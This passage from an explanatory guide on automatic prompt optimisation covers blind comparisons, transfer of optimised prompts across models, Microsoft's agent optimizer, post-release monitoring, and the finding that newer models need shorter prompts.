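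The best check on true quality is a blind comparison by people. Someone at the support desk could read 50 pairs of answers to fresh messages, with one answer from each prompt in random order, and choose the better one in each pair. The pairs should come from messages where the two prompts give different answers. If the prompts were equally good, the new one would win 33 or more pairs less than 2% of the time.

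A real gain on the metric may also not carry over to use. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimised prompts on chess puzzles and then had the models play against a chess engine. The best method raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's puzzle score from 26.3% to 33.9%. In play, its average loss per move went from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn, which is within noise. Two other models also improved at the puzzles but not significantly in play.

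### Releasing the prompt

Commercial tools now carry out part of this process. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) describes one that was in preview in August 2026 and that Microsoft doesn't recommend for production. The user chooses the agent to improve, a dataset and the evaluators. The tool writes alternative instructions, scores them, and shows the prompt before and after with the change on each evaluator. A person then decides whether to release the new version.

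By default, the tool lets the user compare the optimised prompt with the baseline, read the changes and approve them. It doesn't check a requirement unless the user has chosen an evaluator for it. It can rewrite the descriptions that tell an agent when to use each of the agent's tools, but for agents that consist only of a prompt, it can't evaluate what happens when those tools run. If the support desk used it for booking changes, the desk would have to test the bookings itself, and it should keep its 68 test messages out of the tool for the final comparison.

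After release, the desk can track the share of outputs that its software can't read, the share that hit the output limit, how often staff correct a label, and the mix of labels. If the share of "high" labels rises from 12% to 19% in a week, the desk can run the old prompt on some of that week's messages to see whether the messages or the prompt caused the change.

The 66 validation messages are also worth running every day with the prompt unchanged. Each run costs about half a cent with a short prompt, at the assumed price for input tokens. A sudden drop in performance suggests a change on the provider's side, like the one Yang and Li saw.

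### When the model changes

Companies regularly replace their models, and a prompt tuned for one model may not suit the next. The evidence is mixed. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, the prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.00 points, about three quarters of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 mini directly. About half of that increase came from HotpotQA, which gained 27.67 points, while the other five tasks gained 5.3 on average. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) also reports that most prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B helped Gemma-4 and gpt-oss-20b.

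In other studies, gains vanished or reversed when prompts were used on a different model. In *APO-DD* (2026), prompts for separating overlapping conversations improved Qwen3.5-9B's results, but some made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than the starting prompt did. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped optimised prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points. The models gave the same answers as with their original prompts about 90% of the time, so the optimised prompts had little effect to carry over.

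Lesort and colleagues tested 49 transfers of a prompt from one model to another on their chess puzzles. The score rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. The prompt chosen for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the other seven. A prompt for Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, raised the scores of all seven others by 0.18 to 3.10 points.

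A plausible explanation is that facts about the task help any model, while corrections for one model's habits may help only that model. The advice in GEPA's prompt to search for the wider region instead of repeating the question is about how the HotpotQA system works, so it should be useful to most models. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, for example by transferring the two kinds of text separately.

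A new model doesn't always need a new prompt. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a production system from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic changes clearly improved the prompt. Prompts from MIPROv2 made fewer errors on the team's own test, but only because the model said "I don't know" more often, and their accuracy fell on HotpotQA. After a change of model, the desk should therefore score the old prompt unchanged and a short plain prompt before running a new search.

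The short prompt is worth including because newer models often need fewer instructions. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, an Anthropic employee said that examples tend to constrain the newer models. Simon Willison, a programmer who compares the published instructions for Claude's chat product, noticed a smaller cut between versions 4.6 and 4.7 and presumed that the newer model no longer had the habit the removed instructions addressed.

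Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* describes how the company's developers cut about 80% of the prompt for a code-review agent and replaced four specialised reviewers with one. With the same model, Claude Opus 5, they saw no loss of quality, and the cost of a full test run fell from about $20 to $7. In another of the company's agents, an old rule written for an unrelated case had made the agent discard a real problem it had found. Asking a model to shorten a prompt mostly didn't work, because it tended to add another special case instead.

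Upsun's test set contained 25 hand-written cases, and at first the shorter prompt failed some that the old one had passed. The developers decided that five of these failures were false alarms and removed those cases from the set. The old prompt had passed them only because of a phrase left in it by months of small fixes.

Their reasoning is sensible, but dropping cases after seeing which prompt fails them favours the new prompt. It would be safer for someone who hasn't seen the results to decide which cases are faulty. A set of 25 is also too small to rule out a modest loss. If the shorter prompt spoiled 5% of reviews, there would still be a 28% chance of all 25 cases passing.
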